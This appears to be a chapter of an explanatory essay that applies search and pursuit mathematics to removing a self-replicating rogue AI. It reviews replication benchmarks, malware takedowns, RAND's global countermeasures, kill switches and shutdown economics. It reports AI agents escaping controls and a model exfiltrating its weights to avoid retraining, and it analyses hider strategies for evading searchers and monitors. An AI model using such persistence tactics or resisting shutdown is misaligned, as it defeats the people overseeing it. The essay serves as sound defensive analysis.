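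The "cop number" of a network is the smallest number of cops who can always catch the robber. One cop is enough on a tree, a network without loops, because the cop can walk towards the robber until the branch ends. On a ring of four points, the robber can always move to the point opposite a single cop, so one cop never catches the robber, but two can close in from both sides. The smallest network that needs three cops has ten points, according to *Topological Directions in Cops and Robbers* (Bonato and Mohar, 2017).

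Martin Aigner and Michael Fromme proved in 1984 that three cops can always catch a robber on a planar network, meaning one that can be drawn on paper without links crossing, however many points it has. Their proof relies on the fact that one cop can guard a shortest route between two points, A and B. The robber's "shadow" is the point on the route that is as far from A as the robber is, or B itself if the robber is further from A than B is. The robber's distance from A changes by at most one per move, so the shadow never moves more than one step. A cop walking along the route can therefore catch the shadow and stay on it. If the robber then steps onto the route, the robber lands on the shadow and the cop makes the capture on the next move.

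The cops then reduce the robber's territory as follows:

1. Two cops guard two routes that join the same pair of points. The routes form a closed loop, and the robber can't cross it without stepping on a guarded point.
2. The third cop guards a new shortest route through the robber's side of the loop, which splits that territory.
3. The robber is now in one of the smaller parts. Two cops can enclose it, so the other is free to split it again.

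The cops never give up territory, so the robber eventually has nowhere to go. *Guarding isometric subgraphs and Cops and Robber in planar graphs* (2024) shows that the cops can win even if at most two of them move in each round. Bonato and Mohar report that three cops need at most two rounds per point in the network to catch the robber. If the network needs g bridges to keep its links from crossing, catching the robber may take more than three cops, but 2g + 3 are enough.

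In less orderly networks, the number of cops has to grow with the number of points, n. Henri Meyniel conjectured in the 1980s that some fixed multiple of √n would always be enough. Some networks do need about that many. One has 1,986 points, each with 32 neighbours, and no loop shorter than six links. A cop can threaten only one of the robber's neighbouring points at a time, because threatening two would require a shorter loop, so the robber always has a safe move against 31 cops.

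Upper limits proved much harder to find. *Meyniel's conjecture on the cop number* (2013) describes Peter Frankl's early proof that the cops needed become a vanishing share of the points as networks grow. For decades, nobody could prove an upper limit with n raised to a fixed power below 1. Erde did so in November 2026, with a limit of order n^(3/4) × ln n (*A Proof of the Weak Meyniel Conjecture*, 2026). Jesse Geneson independently reached essentially the same result. Erde developed the initial proof strategy with OpenAI's ChatGPT 6.1 Sol. Meyniel's full conjecture, which puts the limit at order √n, is still open. The remaining gap is considerable, since making a network 10,000 times larger increases √n 100-fold and n^(3/4) 1,000-fold.

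Erde's proof treats a visible robber almost like a hidden one. It considers a robber who has picked a whole route at random, and estimates how often one cop could intercept it. The cop predicts where the robber will be at some later time, goes there, and works back along the robber's likely route until they meet. The prediction becomes less reliable as the robber's moves reveal more about the destination. But a position among n points contains at most log₂ n bits of information, and by choosing the right moment the cop can limit the loss to about half of that. The cop then succeeds with probability about 2^(−½ log₂ n), or 1/√n. Each further cop targets the routes that the previous ones would miss, until no safe route is left.

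### Koopman's random search

Guaranteeing capture takes many more searchers when they can't see the evader. In the game of hunters and rabbit, the rabbit is invisible and has to move to a neighbouring point every round, while the hunters can shoot at any points. According to *PSPACE-completeness of the Hunters and Rabbit game* (2026), the number of hunters needed on a rectangular grid is half the length of the shorter side, rounded down, plus one. A 100-by-100 grid therefore takes 51 hunters, whereas three cops could catch a visible robber there, even though cops can't jump around the board as hunters' shots can.

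Those 51 hunters are needed to guarantee success against every path the rabbit might take, but a single searcher who accepts some uncertainty can still do well. Bernard Koopman worked out how well for the US Navy, which was hunting German submarines in the Second World War. *Search Games* (Hohzaki, 2016) dates the academic study of search to Koopman's 1946 book on the subject.

Suppose a target is equally likely to be anywhere in an area A. A searcher moves at speed v and notices anything within a strip of width w, called the sweep width. Real observers miss some objects inside the strip and notice others outside it, so the U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* defines sweep width by comparison with a perfect sensor. An observer who notices half the objects in a ten-kilometre strip has the same sweep width as one who notices every object in a five-kilometre strip.

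Shubert (1975), in *Modeling a Random Search*, sets out Koopman's derivation:

1. In time t the searcher travels a distance vt. Divide this path into n equal pieces, each of which covers an area of wvt/n.
2. The target could be anywhere, so each piece has a probability of wvt/(nA) of finding it.
3. If the pieces are independent, all of them miss with probability (1 − wvt/(nA))^n. As n increases, this approaches e^(−wvt/A).

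The chance of detection by time t is therefore

1 − exp(−wvt/A).

An aircraft flying at 200 km/h whose crew can spot a boat up to 2.5 km away on either side covers 1,000 square kilometres an hour. In an area of 10,000 square kilometres, wv/A is 0.1 per hour, so a random search takes 10 hours on average to find the boat. An orderly sweep that never covers the same water twice would take 5 hours on average if the boat isn't moving.

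| Hours searched | Found by random search | Found by a perfect sweep |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39% | 50% |
| 10 | 63% | 100% |
| 20 | 86% | 100% |
| 30 | 95% | 100% |

In a random search, a hider who hasn't yet been found has the same chance of being found in each hour. If a crew searching for a boat this way needs ten hours on average, then after ten hours without success it should expect to need another ten, because it has learned nothing about where the boat is now.

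Shubert objected to the third step. The formula requires the pieces of the path to be independent, however short they are, but a real searcher can't jump from one place to another, and one who wanders aimlessly keeps crossing the same ground. Shubert found that doubling the length of a long, narrow strait makes such a searcher take about four times as long, while Koopman's formula implies twice as long. To do as well as the formula predicts, a searcher has to plan a path that spreads over the whole area.

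### Choosing where to hide

Koopman also asked how to divide a search between places that are not equally likely to hold the target. Suppose a submarine is in one bay with probability 80% and another with probability 20%, and that one unit of effort in the correct bay finds it 63% of the time. The best plan is to search only the likelier bay for the first 1.39 units of effort. By then, the chance that the submarine is there and the searchers have missed it has fallen from 80% to 20%, matching the chance that it is in the other bay, so further effort should be split equally between the two.

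A captain who knew this plan would choose the other bay. Hohzaki explains that early analysts could mostly ignore such choices because submarines were so much slower than the ships and aircraft looking for them. As submarines became more mobile, analysts increasingly treated search as a game in which the hider also chooses a strategy, so both sides need to be unpredictable.

When a hider stays in one spot on a known network, the "value" is the average search time if both sides play as well as possible. Mathematicians have worked it out for many layouts. Suppose the searcher starts at a known point on a 30-kilometre ring road and covers one kilometre per minute. If the searcher tosses a coin to choose a direction, a hider 10 kilometres along the ring is equally likely to last 10 minutes or 20. The average is 15 minutes wherever the hider is. The hider can guarantee the same average by picking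 a random spot.

The same length of road could instead form three 10-kilometre dead ends that meet at the searcher's starting point. The hider goes to the end of one of them, chosen at random. The searcher reaches the three ends after 10, 30 and 50 minutes, so the hider lasts 30 minutes on average. That is twice as long as before, because the searcher has to go back along each dead end before trying the next.

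Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński (2025) summarise the general results in *Strategic hiding and exploration in networks*. If a searcher can walk every link exactly once and return to the start, as on the ring, the value is half the total length of the network. On a tree, it is the full length. Both values are half the length of the shortest round trip that covers every link, called a Chinese postman tour. The searcher can follow that tour in a random direction on any network, and the tour is never more than twice the network's total length (*On the Approximation Ratio of the Random Chinese Postman Tour for Network Search*, 2015). A hider who stays still therefore can't expect to last longer than it would take to walk every link once.

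These results assume that the searcher has a map. Bloch and colleagues study a hider who also builds the network, such as a company hiding its data from an intruder. The company wants its data close to the entrance for convenience but hard for the intruder to find. If the network can't contain loops, the best design is a chain of machines leading to a cluster of dead ends. Adding one loop makes the search harder, because the intruder doesn't know where the loop is. Here the defender is the one hiding, so a rogue AI isn't the only side that can benefit from hiding.

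### A moving hider

In 1965 the mathematician Rufus Isaacs proposed a game in which a monster searches a completely dark room for a princess. Both know the shape of the room, and the monster catches the princess when it comes within a short distance of her. The princess tries to delay capture for as long as possible. Shmuel Gal solved the game in the late 1970s for rooms that are large compared with the capture distance.

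Gal's princess runs to a random place, waits there for a while, then runs to another random place. If she waited too long, the monster could find her with an orderly sweep, but if she kept running, she would be more likely to bump into it. The monster divides the room into many narrow strips, searches one chosen at random, then chooses another, because an orderly sweep would give the princess a chance to slip into an area it had just searched.

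With this play, the average time to capture is about A/(wv), the same as in Koopman's formula, where w is twice the capture distance. In the aircraft example, that is 10 hours, compared with 5 for a boat that stays still. Being able to move therefore roughly doubles the average time a hider in the dark can evade capture. Moving helps only because the searcher can't assume that areas it has searched are still clear.

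*Hunter, Cauchy Rabbit, and Optimal Kakeya Sets* (Babichenko, Peres and colleagues, 2012) analyses a similar game on a ring of n points. A hunter moves at most one step per turn, while a rabbit can jump to any point. Neither sees the other. A rabbit that jumped to a random point every turn would have a 1/n chance of landing on the hunter each turn, so it would last about n turns. When both sides play their best strategies, the average capture time is of order n log n, so the rabbit can last longer by a factor of roughly log n if it jumps more cleverly.

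The rabbit evades the hunter by making many short jumps and a few long ones. If it is equally likely to be at any of the n points on each turn, it will meet the hunter once every n turns on average, whatever else it does. But short jumps make those meetings cluster, because they leave the rabbit near the hunter. If the game continued after a capture, several more would probably follow. Since the average stays the same, clusters must be rare, and the chance of any capture in the first n turns falls to about 1/log n.

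The hunter, by contrast, wants coincidences spread evenly over time. On a ring of n points, a hunter who walks at full speed and reverses direction at random can take about n^(3/2) turns to catch a rabbit that repeatedly walks √n steps to the right and then jumps 2√n to the left. Choosing a random speed as well as a random starting point reduces this to order n log n. When the ring grows from 1,000 points to a million, n^(3/2) grows about 32,000-fold but n log n only 2,000-fold, so the random speed matters a great deal. On other networks, a good hunter needs a time of order n log d, where d is the greatest distance between any two points, according to *A Property of Random Walks on a Cycle Graph* (2015), so a network with many points but short distances gives the rabbit little extra time.

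### Why searchers usually win in the end

On a ring of four points, a robber can evade a single cop forever by watching the cop's moves, even if the cop sees everything. A rabbit that can jump anywhere but can't see the hunter has no such defense, so even a hunter who sees nothing always catches it eventually.

If searchers have at least a fixed chance p of finding the hider in each period, whatever the hider does, the search takes at most 1/p periods on average. A searcher who keeps looking in a bounded space and always has that chance will therefore find a single hider eventually. An AI with only one hidden copy would be in a poor position against people who never stopped looking.

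The requirement that p hold whatever the hider does is hard to meet. An AI that could read the searchers' plans, as CISA's testers read the security team's email, would be more like the robber than the rabbit. The guarantee also fails if nobody searches some of the possible hiding places. Suppose searchers can inspect 90% of the computers in a country. Their chance of finding a copy placed at random would level off at 90%, but it would be zero if the AI knew which computers they couldn't inspect and hid on one of those.

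### Finding every copy

An AI could also make copies, so that people have to find all of them. Suppose there are k copies, each hidden independently, and that a random search can come across any of them at any time. If finding one particular copy takes an average time T, the first discovery comes after T/k on average, because any of the k copies will do. The next takes T/(k − 1), and the last takes T. Finding all of them takes

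T × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k).

The table applies this to boats in the aircraft example, where T is 10 hours.

| Boats | Average time to find all | Time for a 95% chance of finding all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 hours | 30 hours |
| 10 | 29 hours | 53 hours |
| 100 | 52 hours | 76 hours |
| 1,000 | 75 hours | 99 hours |

Making 1,000 copies instead of one multiplies the average time needed to find them all by only about 7.5. The crew would find half of the 1,000 boats in about 7 hours, but finding the last ten would take 29 hours, so fast early progress doesn't mean the search will end soon.

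Independence matters here too, because the search would speed up if each discovery revealed where other copies were, perhaps through payment records or network traffic. If some copies were better hidden than others, the best-hidden one would largely determine how long the search took. With 999 boats that take 10 hours each to find and one that takes 1,000 hours, the search would last about 1,000 hours. An AI might therefore gain more from one excellent hiding place than from hundreds of ordinary ones. The calculation also treats removal as instant. If each discovery started a week-long investigation by the same team, 1,000 copies would keep the team busy for about 19 years.

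### When copies make more copies

The sum above assumes that the number of copies never increases. Suppose instead that each copy produces new ones at a rate b, and that searchers remove each copy at a rate r. If r is at least b, the searchers will eventually remove them all. If b is larger, the number of copies may keep growing, though the searchers could still remove them all by chance while there are only a few.

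Let q be the probability that a single copy and all its descendants eventually disappear. The first thing to happen to the copy is removal, with probability r/(b + r), or copying, with probability b/(b + r). After copying there are two copies, and both of their lines have to die out, which has probability q². So

q = r/(b + r) + [b/(b + r)] × q².

The solutions are q = 1 and q = r/b, and when b is larger than r, the second is the correct one. If there are k copies to begin with and their fates are independent, all of them disappear with probability

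(r/b)^k.

| Copying is faster than removal by | 1 copy at the start | 10 copies | 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 91% | 37% |
| 10% | 91% | 39% | 0.007% |
| 100% | 50% | 0.1% | Almost 0% |

If an AI copies itself 10% faster than searchers remove its copies, it will probably be eliminated if it starts with one copy outside, but almost certainly not if it has a hundred. The same search effort can therefore be enough in the first days after an escape and almost certain to fail a little later. Searchers who started late would have to raise the removal rate r above the copying rate b. If they kept it there, they would be certain to remove every copy eventually.

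Even when searchers are certain to remove every copy of the AI eventually, it can take them a long time. Suppose they remove each copy after one day on average. If the copies don't reproduce, clearing 1,000 of them typically takes about 7 days. If each copy also produces 0.9 new ones per day, it typically takes about 50 days.

Copies can't multiply without limit, because they need computers to run on. With any fixed limit, a run of bad luck will eventually remove them all, even when copying is faster than removal, but this may take a very long time. Suppose the removal rate is one per copy per day and the copying rate is 1.1. If only 100 suitable computers exist and the AI starts with all of them, it lasts 47 years on average. With 200 computers, it lasts about 300,000 years. A persistent searcher still wins in a bounded space, but far too late to help the defenders. Cutting the number of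 computers that could host a copy might achieve much more than searching them a little faster.

The model also assumes that each copy's survival is independent of the others'. A security update that fixed the same vulnerability everywhere might remove thousands of copies at once, which would help the searchers far more than the average removal rate implies. An AI could protect itself by using different methods in different places, though each copy would then take more work. Copying might also attract attention and so increase r, in which case an AI that wanted to last would have to choose between copying itself quickly and avoiding notice.

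### Growing spaces and tired searchers

A hider that has just escaped can be in more and more places as time passes. Suppose somebody sights a submarine that can travel at 10 km/h in any direction. After t hours it could be anywhere in a circle with an area of 100πt² square kilometres. An aircraft that covers 1,000 square kilometres an hour has a hazard of about 3.18/t² per hour. If the aircraft arrives t₀ hours after the sighting and searches forever, those hazards add up to only 3.18/t₀, so the total chance of success is

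1 − exp(−3.18/t₀).

The aircraft has an 80% chance of finding the submarine if it arrives after two hours, 55% after four and 33% after eight. The crew cannot make up for the delay later unless more aircraft join them or the submarine has no more sea to flee into.

Whether the searchers eventually succeed depends on how fast the search space grows. If it grows by the same amount every hour, the hazards add up without limit and the searchers will eventually succeed. If it doubles at regular intervals, they might never succeed. In the original aircraft example, a search area that doubled every 10 hours would give the boat a 24% chance of escaping forever. The searchers could restore a steady hazard by doubling their effort just as often.

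In an unbounded space, the average search time can be infinite even if the searcher is certain to find the target. Shubert shows that this happens along an endless line when both the searcher and the target wander at random. Most searches end reasonably soon, but a few last so long that they make the average infinite. A searcher can keep the average finite without moving faster, by sweeping back and forth across the starting point and going further by a fixed multiple each time. A good plan can therefore offset some of the advantage the hider gains from having more room.

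The searchers also have to keep going. Kissinger's guerrilla could win by lasting until the other side tired, and a hider can do the same without fighting. If the aircraft crew stopped searching after 30 hours, a single boat would have only a 5% chance of escaping, but about 50 out of 1,000 boats would escape.

Searchers often can't be sure that anything is left to find. If they begin with a 50% belief that a boat is in the area, 30 hours without seeing one should lower it to 4.7%. A government might reasonably stop paying for the search then if only one boat were at stake. With an AI that could copy itself, being wrong would do much more harm. A single remaining copy that faced no further removal would take about 7.5 times the average copying time to grow back to 1,000 copies. This figure comes from the same sum, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, that gave the time needed to find 1,000 copies.

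## Could an AI that had spread beyond its developer be removed?

The copies in the search calculations always had computers to run on, but an AI that had left its developer's network would have to find its own. It would need chips fast enough to run it, and either the money to rent them or the skill to break into other people's. It would also have to make new copies faster than people removed the old ones.

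METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, described this danger in November 2024 as "rogue replication", in which AI agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. This was mostly a forecast at the time, but models can now do much of it in tests. AI companies have nonetheless stopped treating the ability as a reason for special safeguards. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's safety policy once treated replication as such a reason, reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024, and dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI still researches replication but no longer makes a model's release depend on it.

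### What models have done in tests

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 simplified tasks that an AI would have to master to replicate. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models tested by summer 2025 succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power and were weaker at copying themselves onto new machines and keeping access to them, the skills that matter most for persistence. The institute thought models were unlikely to succeed in the real world, where they would have to complete several such tasks in a row without anyone noticing.

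Air and colleagues, from the research group Palisade, tested a longer sequence in which each model had to break into a vulnerable server, install a language model there and get it to answer questions.

| Model | Released | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
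| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | – | 16 of 48 (33%) |

The Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of a Qwen model, whose weights anyone can download. Their results measure how well they could install a model, not whether they could escape from their developers. The table also leaves out runs in which the model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time.

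The copies could make further copies, though less reliably. A larger Qwen model succeeded in 19% of its first break-in attempts, 9% of its second and 6% of its third. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B, given a single instruction, spread from one rented machine to three more, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes before the researchers stopped it.

Even a 6% success rate could be enough for rapid growth. At that rate, a copy needs about 17 attempts to produce another. A successful attempt took up to an hour, so if failures take as long, each copy could produce a new one in less than a day. To stop the growth, people would have to remove each copy within about 17 hours on average. By comparison, Air and colleagues cite a 2024 Mandiant report in which companies took a median of 10 days just to detect an intruder.

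That calculation assumes an endless supply of easy targets, which the internet doesn't offer. The test servers each had one simple weakness and no other defences, and the models knew where to find them. Few servers on the internet have suitable chips, and Air and colleagues think the main obstacle would be finding ones that a model could break into.

An AI could also rent its computers. The smaller Qwen models run on a single chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, so running one copy would cost roughly $9,000 to $18,000 a year, and running a thousand would cost $9 million to $18 million. Success on simplified tasks is not evidence that a model could earn that much or keep its accounts open once people were looking for it.

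An AI that could run on cheap household devices might not need rented or stolen servers. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, an Anthropic study published in October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) estimate that small models may be months away from replicating on devices such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tested. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps separately but made mistakes when combining them. Stronger models, starting with GLM-5.2, could complete the whole process in simplified tests. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to reach the same level by the end of 2026.

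Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the tests left out some security steps. Critics quoted in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) add that the experiments don't show self-replication, because the model in control ran on other computers. The study is therefore better evidence that small devices can host a model than that a model could spread between them unaided.

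Zhou and Freeman expect such an AI to double its numbers only every few days. If doubling took three days, one copy would become about a thousand in a month and a million in two. Removing each copy after an average of 4.3 days would stop the growth. That is plenty of time for a security team, but the owner of a TV box would probably take much longer.

Models would also have to attempt this, and the UK AI Security Institute has found no evidence that any has spontaneously tried to replicate. Air and colleagues cite an experiment that trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. Current models may lack any lasting drive to spread, but particular circumstances can lead them to copy out their weights.

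### Conficker and Emotet

Malware is the closest historical record of people trying to remove something that copies itself. The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed the month before. By January 2009, estimates of infected computers ranged from 9 million to 15 million.

Infected machines checked a changing list of web addresses for instructions. In February 2009, Microsoft and other organisations announced a joint effort to take control of those addresses before the worm's creators could use them. The creators responded with a version that tried many more addresses and could also pass instructions directly between infected machines. The defenders still largely kept them from using the network, and the large attack that many people feared never came.

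Removing the Conficker worm was much harder, because millions of owners had to clean or update their own computers. Microsoft still counted about 1.7 million infected machines in mid-2011 and about 400,000 in mid-2015, so the number halved roughly every two years. People could tolerate the remaining infections because the worm could not improve without its authors.

Emotet began in 2014 as a program that stole bank details and grew into a service that gave other criminals access to infected computers. On 27 January 2021, Europol announced that authorities in eight countries had taken control of its servers. According to the US Justice Department, Emotet had infected more than 1.6 million computers since the previous April. Police then used Emotet's own update system to send infected machines a file that deleted the program on 25 April.

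This was about as close to a complete shutdown as malware has come. But police had not caught everyone who could rebuild the network after its copies were removed, and Emotet returned that November with help from another criminal network, TrickBot. By March 2022, the telecoms company Lumen had counted about 130,000 newly infected computers in 179 countries.

The Conficker worm survived on machines that nobody cleaned, and the Emotet botnet returned because people rebuilt it. An AI might be able to persist in both ways, since it could rewrite its own tools without a human author, and anyone who had its weights could restart it.

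### Chips, data and power

A large AI model is much harder to hide than a worm. Conficker took up less than a megabyte, while the larger Qwen model in Palisade's tests took up about 119 gigabytes, over 100,000 times as much. Sending it takes at least 16 minutes at one gigabit per second and about 13 hours over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second. Security experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* expect such transfers to produce a lot of suspicious traffic on a monitored network. One of them, Watkins, said a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not currently replicate itself because it needs too many resources.

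The traffic would stand out less in places that could run a large model. Companies with suitable chips often move files of this size and keep AI models running all day, so Air and colleagues expect a copy to be hard to distinguish from normal work. The two chips that run the larger Qwen model can draw about 1.4 kilowatts of electricity, which would be noticeable in a house but trivial in a data centre.

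The need for chips helps searchers mainly by leaving fewer places to look. The Conficker worm could run on almost any Windows computer, while a leading model needs expensive hardware that a limited number of organisations own. Those organisations also have staff who can inspect the hardware and switch it off.

An AI therefore has to trade ability against concealment. A copy that runs on a TV box could be almost impossible to find, but it would be much less capable than a leading model, and therefore much less likely to achieve a complete win. Copies of a leading model would be more dangerous but would have fewer places to hide. This tradeoff protects people less as developers fit more ability into smaller models, and the protection would disappear if a model that could run on household devices were also able to defeat people.

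### RAND's three last resorts

If people could not remove the copies one by one, governments might look for a way to attack them all at once. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three measures that the United States could conceivably take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. It assumes an AI so dangerous that people would accept enormous damage to stop it, and excludes local measures such as cutting the power to one data centre.

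The most destructive option is to explode nuclear warheads high above the ground. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics. Vermeer estimates that one warhead would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 warheads, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover.

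Even then, the AI's computers might survive. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the pulse to about a tenth of its strength, and large data centres may be well shielded. Power grids are more vulnerable, so the attack might cut off the AI's electricity, but people would lose theirs too. If the AI recovered from backups or had shielded robots, people would have to fight it without the equipment they had destroyed. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer doubts that all the conditions for success could hold at once.

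Shutting down the internet would stop the AI from spreading and coordinating its copies, but the internet has no central switch. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- **Routing.** The government would need control of nearly all the largest network operators, most of which are probably outside the United States. A capable AI might also find routes through smaller networks.
- **The address system.** Twelve organisations run the servers at the top of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, and nine have their headquarters in the United States. This makes them easier to reach, but stored records would keep most lookups working for about a day, and the AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
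- **Physical connections.** Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Hundreds of other exchange points, along with private and satellite links, would still carry some of it.

Vermeer points out that all three would contain the AI without removing it. In the copying-and-removal model, containment could still allow defenders to remove the AI, because even slow removal eventually succeeds once copying stops. But people would have to find the copies without the internet, while hospitals, banks and power companies struggled without it. The number of computers infected with Conficker took about two years to halve when the internet was working normally, and no country could keep the internet off that long without terrible harm.

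The remaining option is to use specialised AI against the rogue one. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", which would copy themselves widely and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, and "hunter/killer" AI, which would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. Both would do less damage than a nuclear pulse or an internet shutdown, and Vermeer considers them more likely to work, but nobody has built them.

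An AI built to hunt the rogue one would need enough freedom to beat an opponent with no restrictions, yet people would have to keep it under control. Vermeer suspects that these requirements may be incompatible. The hunter's main advantage would be computing power, since it could use whole data centres openly while the rogue AI had to rely on whatever it could steal. This reverses the usual worry, in which the rogue AI has the advantage because of its superior skill. titotal has a similar idea of using a weaker but loyal AI with more resources. But if people lost control of the hunter, they would have two rogue AIs to remove.

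Vermeer concludes that current tools, even in combination, are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has already spread worldwide. Governments that had planned together could respond with many local measures instead of one desperate global one. The paper's strongest recommendation is to prevent such a spread.

### Switches built before an escape

In September 2026, companies were working on ways to stop an AI much earlier. OpenAI changed its response system after a group of its AI agents escaped their controls and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, another AI now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to dangerous behaviour. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI says this monitoring would have raised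 the alarm more than a day before the break-in, and wants to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases.

Half an hour is about how long the fastest copies took in Palisade's tests, so a pause could come just in time or slightly too late. A pause also depends on the monitor detecting the attack. Anthropic tested its own monitor on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitor caught 8 every time and 12 some of the time, but missed the other 20 in all ten trials. An AI that found one of those 20 could probably repeat it undetected, so running the same monitor more often would add little protection.

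Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an agent uses, from a single request up to a company's entire account. This would stop an agent from using the company's systems even if staff didn't know where it was running. It would not stop a copy that used other accounts it had stolen.

A 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, would make AI chips run only with a valid licence, so an AI that had escaped would lose its hardware when the licence expired. Axios reports that versions of this technology exist but would need to be made harder to bypass. Countries with access to AI chips would also have to cooperate to put the mechanism in all the most advanced ones. Chips already in use would not have it, and it would not stop a small model running on a TV box.

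Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, in *AI Kill Switches*, describe possible switches at every level from chips and data centres to networks and software. They warn that stopping an agent that has escaped without its developer's knowledge may require using several broad switches at once, which would cause more disruption and involve coordinating more people. Defenders also have to find out where the AI is running and who controls the relevant switch, then check that the switch worked.

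The best time to use any of these switches is while the AI still runs on machines its developer controls. California's governor ordered work on an AI kill switch in September. Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the British government rejected calls for one the same month.

### What has a surviving AI gained?

If all of this fails and some copies survive, but the AI cannot defeat people either, it has achieved persistence. Whether it is any closer to a complete win depends mainly on how its abilities grow compared with the defences against it.

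Suppose the AI starts with a thousandth of the defenders' computing power, and theirs doubles every two years. If the AI's doubles every year, it catches up after about 20 years. If it doubles every three months, it catches up in less than three years. If both double every two years, it never catches up. A hidden AI that grows more slowly than its opponents falls further behind even if nobody finds it. However, computing power is only a rough measure of strength, and an AI might be able to attack successfully long before it caught up.

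To benefit from a stalemate, the AI would have to improve without exposing itself. Running a model on scattered devices is much easier than training a better one on them, so the AI might need large data centres, where people would be more likely to find it. It could download someone else's stronger model, but that model might not share its goals, which is also why LLM-X hesitated to build a successor. The AI would also have to avoid removal in the meantime.

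People could help a hidden AI by becoming more vulnerable to it. Stix and colleagues expect society to give AI systems more and more access to important work and probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI could cause a loss of control as soon as something went wrong. They think people would then have to prevent such a trigger indefinitely, with monitoring, restrictions and emergency plans. A hidden AI could gain even if its abilities stayed the same, because each newly connected power station or weapons system would give it another target.

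A stalemate helps people if they use the time to make such attacks harder. They could fix the flaws that let copies spread, keep critical systems off the internet and build better AI to search for the rogue one. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a more optimistic RAND paper, which argues that practical safeguards could protect American infrastructure against a superintelligence. The essay adds that defences this strong would be valuable even without a rogue AI, because they would also stop people from using an obedient AI to seize power.

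This view requires defences to improve faster than the AI's attacks, including new kinds of attack. The new AI systems that people build for protection must also be trustworthy, or the stalemate would only give people time to create a second opponent. Finally, the improvements must reach even the weakest systems. The Conficker worm infected millions of computers even though Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw before the worm appeared.

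## Would people use a shutdown option against a valuable AI?

The shutdown switches that companies and governments are building help only if somebody uses them. In the earlier race between two hazards, a 2% chance per round of permanently removing the AI limited its eventual chance of winning to 4.8%. If people took only one in ten of those opportunities, because the AI was earning too much money or the evidence looked thin, the AI's chance of winning would rise to 33% without any increase in its capabilities.

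### When is a week's shutdown worth the cost?

Let p be the probability that a shutdown would prevent a catastrophe, L the loss from that catastrophe and C the cost of the shutdown. Someone who weighs expected losses should shut the AI down when

p × L > C,

which means whenever p is above C/L.

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.3 billion a week, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). If a week's shutdown would forfeit that revenue but prevent a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, society should accept the shutdown whenever the probability of catastrophe is above 0.13%. A company that expected to bear only 1% of the loss would wait until the probability reached 13%.

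Revenue is a rough measure of the cost. Customers would lose more than they pay, since people rarely buy things worth less to them than the price. But the company would save on computing, and some customers would do their work a week later. The $1 trillion loss is also arbitrary, and is less than 1% of what the world produces in a year. A loss of $100 trillion would lower society's threshold to 0.0013%, and extinction would lower it further.

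The 1% share is the most doubtful assumption. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). If its AI caused a $1 trillion disaster and the company collapsed, its owners would lose nearly $1 trillion, so their threshold would be close to society's. The thresholds diverge when the disaster is much larger than the company. In a $100 trillion disaster, the owners' shares can't lose more than $965 billion, or about 1% of the total. The owners would then wait for a probability of 0.14%, about a hundred times society's threshold. This counts only their shares, and a disaster that large would presumably hurt them in other ways.

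Competition makes a company more reluctant to stop. Suppose some customers left for good during the week-long shutdown, cutting Anthropic's value by 1%, or $9.7 billion. The shutdown would then cost the company about $11 billion in total. If the company would bear only $10 billion of a $1 trillion loss, it would lose less money by keeping the AI running, even if catastrophe were certain. Society would lose much less from those departures, because the customers would still get AI from another company.

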